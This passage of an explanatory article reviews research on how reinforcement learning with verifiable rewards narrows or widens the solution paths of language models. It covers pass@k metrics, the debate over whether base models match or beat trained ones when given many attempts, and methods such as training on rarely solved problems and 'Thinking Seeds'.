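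With a physical machine, the damage from a visit may matter more than the number of visits. The simulated walker loses 100 points at the cliff, but a real robot that falls may need repairs before it can take another step. Some states also resemble the prison cell, since a robot lying on its back learns nothing more until someone picks it up. Operators often most want the agent to know what to do in these states, and a simulator can provide the experience without the damage. But what the agent learns there is only as accurate as the simulator, which engineers have usually checked best for movements the robot already makes.

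## Language models trained by reinforcement learning and the solution paths they stop using

Reinforcement learning seems to narrow language models too, although they start with far more knowledge than a blank table. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. To make it better at mathematics or programming, they often then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks the final results, and training makes the successful answers more likely.

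### How the terms carry over

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) defines a state as the prompt plus the text generated so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. Under this definition, the route is the set of reasoning paths that the model still produces, and the return is the average score of single answers.

The comparison with the grid is weakest on prior knowledge. Unlike the grid agent, a language model has already learned in pretraining to continue a vast number of partial answers, including many that never come up during reinforcement learning. Given one of these, the model may still finish it well. Reinforcement learning may only have made the model less likely to produce that partial answer on its own.

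It is also harder to say that a path is gone, because a model usually picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, and few of these are exactly zero. The claim that a model no longer produces a solution means that the solution didn't appear in some number of samples.

### Pass@k

To look for narrowing, researchers let a model answer the same problem many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, averaged over all the problems. If a single answer to a problem is correct with probability p, its pass@k is

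1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is the average score of single answers, and so corresponds to the return.

Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 50%. Another model solves every problem with probability 0.1. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%, and its pass@k exceeds the first model's from k = 7. Ranking the models by pass@1 would put the first far ahead without showing that it never solves half of the problems.

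Evaluators don't know p, so they draw n answers (at least k), count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer out of ten, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 into the first formula would give 0.41, and on average that shortcut comes out too low.

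Pass@k doesn't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess, and it doesn't measure how many different ways a model can solve a problem. A model that has stopped using nine of its ten methods can keep a pass@k of 100% with the tenth.

### Base models ahead at large k

The current dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks, mostly using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and then passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems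 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 kept falling.

Yue and colleagues checked several other explanations. To see whether the base models were guessing, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions it solved, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Programming tasks, where an answer has to pass a set of tests and guessing hardly helps, showed the same trend. Making the trained model's sampling as random as the base model's improved its results only slightly. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions clearly beat the base model at every k, so the network could have learned more.

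A smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same thing by starting with 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong with its most likely answer but got right after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

### Measures that also check the reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k gives base models too much credit for guesses. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K (CoT is short for "chain of thought"), counts a correct answer only if another language model approves the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model at every K up to 1,024.

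They also explain why a reward for correct answers could improve reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem and divides by the standard deviation σ. For large groups of answers, sound reasoning then has an average advantage of

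(1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ

where p_c is the share of answers with sound reasoning. This is positive, so training raises that share. But the theorem covers only the total share, and a model could raise it by repeating a single sound method.

CoT-Pass@k also depends on a judge that detects bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* by changing one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and leaving the final answer alone. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two larger judges did no better on these errors.

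This weakens Wen and colleagues' case but doesn't overturn it. A judge that misses a single wrong digit might still reject the much worse reasoning of an older base model, and the gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k did average 19.7 points on the older generation of models, compared with only 4.1 on current ones. The audit also found that raising the limit on answer length could change pass@64 by more than 50 points, so a comparison under a tight limit may partly measure how often answers get cut off.

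### Problems the base model never solved

Other evidence against Yue and colleagues comes from problems where the base model has almost no successes to reinforce. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes the prolonged training method ProRL as solving some problems that extensive sampling from the base model never solved. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) locates ProRL's gains in puzzles where the base model does badly, and adds a clearer example of its own. A 4-billion-parameter model had a pass@128 of 0% on the Manufactoria-HAS task family, then solved the whole family after several stages of reinforcement learning.

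That result is hard to explain as only a reshuffling of existing solutions. All 128 attempts at each of the 100 test tasks failed, which makes 12,800 failures in a row. If every task had the same chance of success, the rule of three would put that chance below about 0.02%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. RLVR typically samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, a reasonable estimate of the success rate p is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it concentrates probability on the answers the model already favours. Only problems with no correct answer among the eight still have much room for improvement, but in ordinary training most updates go to the other problems.

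Their training runs fit this. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times did become solvable, but a larger number dropped out, so the total hid the gains. (A problem with 256 failures can still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, so some of the "new" solutions may have been rare old ones.)

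When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all its sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. Training on these problems can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which shifts probability to answers the model hasn't sampled. The researchers used this effect in a method that concentrates updates on problems the model rarely or never solves. The table gives pass@256 for the base model, REINFORCE and their method.

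| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Updates on rarely solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method mostly prevents a loss. Its one large gain over the base model is on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so 10 points equal three problems. Its pass@1 is slightly lower than that of the best alternative on each benchmark. Chen and colleagues tested it only on models with about 7 billion parameters, using one training set.

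The papers reporting narrowing and those reporting expansion disagree less than their titles suggest. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) limits its claim of narrowing to training without outside exploration. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports an expansion, but achieves it by adding small hints from a teacher on problems just beyond the model's reach. Both are compatible with the view that ordinary RLVR mainly sharpens what the base model can already do, and that going further takes a deliberate change in the training data.

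### Openings that still work

None of this shows whether a model has forgotten a lost solution or just no longer starts it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished these cases using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 both make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution, so the researchers could measure coverage as the share the model found in 320 attempts. The table shows three stages of a run that trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO.

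| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Training widened the model's range at first, probably in large part because the base model hardly ever wrote an answer in the required format. The range then shrank, but the final model still beats the base model in every column, so comparing only those two would not show the loss.

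Zhou and Li found 28 openings (a first number and operation, such as "4 ×") that led to solutions at training step 50 but never appeared in 320 attempts by the final model, at step 275. When they supplied these openings and let the model continue, the final model completed a valid solution 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% at step 50, a difference within sampling error. So the final model could still do the arithmetic for these openings.

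Across a broader set of openings, the final model solved the problem 26.1% of the time with an opening supplied and 6.0% without one. In similar tests, the trained model was given first calculations that the base model had found but the trained model had stopped using. It finished 85.0% of these correctly on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500. By contrast, the humanoid robots often fell when they took over from another policy.

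The skills a model retains help little unless it is given the start of a solution. At step 275, the model still failed 33 of the problems it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each. Asking for a different method barely raised coverage. Blending some of the final network's layers with their step-50 versions raised it from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering pass@1.

Narrowing also isn't inevitable. RLVR raised average pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks from 78.4% to 82.8% in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model that had first gone through two other kinds of training. A Qwen model of the same size that went straight from pretraining to RLVR stayed almost level, going from 75.4% to 76.0%, but it lost some variety. On one GSM8K problem about cookies, 10 of the base Qwen model's 59 correct answers worked backwards from the final number and none of the trained model's 64 attempts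 did, although both versions had a pass@64 of 100%.

### Thinking Seeds

In *Thinking Seeds*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier version of a model could supply the lost states. The earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) wrote the first half of an answer, and the final checkpoint wrote the rest. For k below 8, this relay had no consistent advantage over using the final checkpoint alone. From k = 8 upwards, it did consistently better on the hard benchmarks.

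The final model can therefore use partial answers that it rarely writes itself. But the comparison doesn't include the earlier checkpoint working alone, which might also have done well at large k, so it isn't clear how much the final model contributed.

Yang and colleagues then built a training method on the idea, much like restarting a robot from its own past states. Every T steps, the current model writes answers for the next T batches of problems. Training uses the first batch of answers unchanged. For each later batch, the method cuts the answers short, and the model at that step continues from what remains, called a seed.

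Yang and colleagues suggest that seeds might help most with hard problems, though they haven't measured this benefit directly. In GRPO, a group of eight answers provides no learning signal if all eight get the same reward. With a success rate of 5%, this happens in about 66% of groups. If the seeds provided better starting points that doubled the success rate to 10%, it would happen in about 43%.

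| Task and model | Ordinary training | With seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.30 | 51.16 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.77 | 54.45 |
| Programming, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 48.58 | 52.19 |

In the programming task, the model learned only from the continuation. When it also trained on the seed's tokens, it scored 50.20. This supports the view that old states are useful starting points, even if the old actions are not worth imitating. Each training step took 10–20% longer.

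These scores are averages of single answers, so they don't show whether the method preserved a wider range of solutions. In the mathematics results with T = 2, every seed comes from a model only one update old, which can hardly have reached states that the current model has lost. Yet the average had already risen from 48.30 to 50.64, most of the total improvement. Either the seeds also help in some other way, or results vary considerably between runs. Yang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

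### Local updates and what they leave alone

Nie gives a more general explanation of why reinforcement learning could both preserve abilities and leave gaps. Every method of training a language model after pretraining involves choosing states and a signal. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy example answers, so its states come from the examples, even if the model would never write such text. Reinforcement learning uses states from the model's own answers. It changes behaviour in states the model already reaches and puts no direct pressure on behaviour in other states, so it doesn't teach the model how to continue from a beginning it never writes.

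Nie tested this on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using GSM8K as the task to improve and two general tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU, to measure what the model forgot.

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.436 |
| Mild fine-tuning | 0.512 | 0.295 | 0.444 |
| Aggressive fine-tuning | 0.420 | 0.245 | 0.364 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.472 | 0.290 | 0.442 |
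| Aggressively fine-tuned model as teacher | 0.466 | 0.275 | 0.430 |

Reinforcement learning improved the target task with little forgetting, consistent with the theory. But mild fine-tuning caused just as little forgetting and improved GSM8K more, so these rows don't show that the choice of states made the difference. The last row is better evidence, because there a student model wrote the beginnings of answers and learned from short continuations written by the aggressively fine-tuned model. The student scored higher than its teacher on all three tests, presumably because it learned the teacher's responses without entering the teacher's bad states. Nie describes the study as small and the results as support for a hypothesis.

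The Countdown results fit this account. Every answer begins at the prompt, so training repeatedly adjusts the choice of opening, and Zhou and Li found most of the change there. The states that follow an abandoned opening get no direct updates, and the model kept its skill in them. But further training on the preferred openings could still damage that skill through the shared parameters, and the model would no longer produce the answers that might correct the damage.
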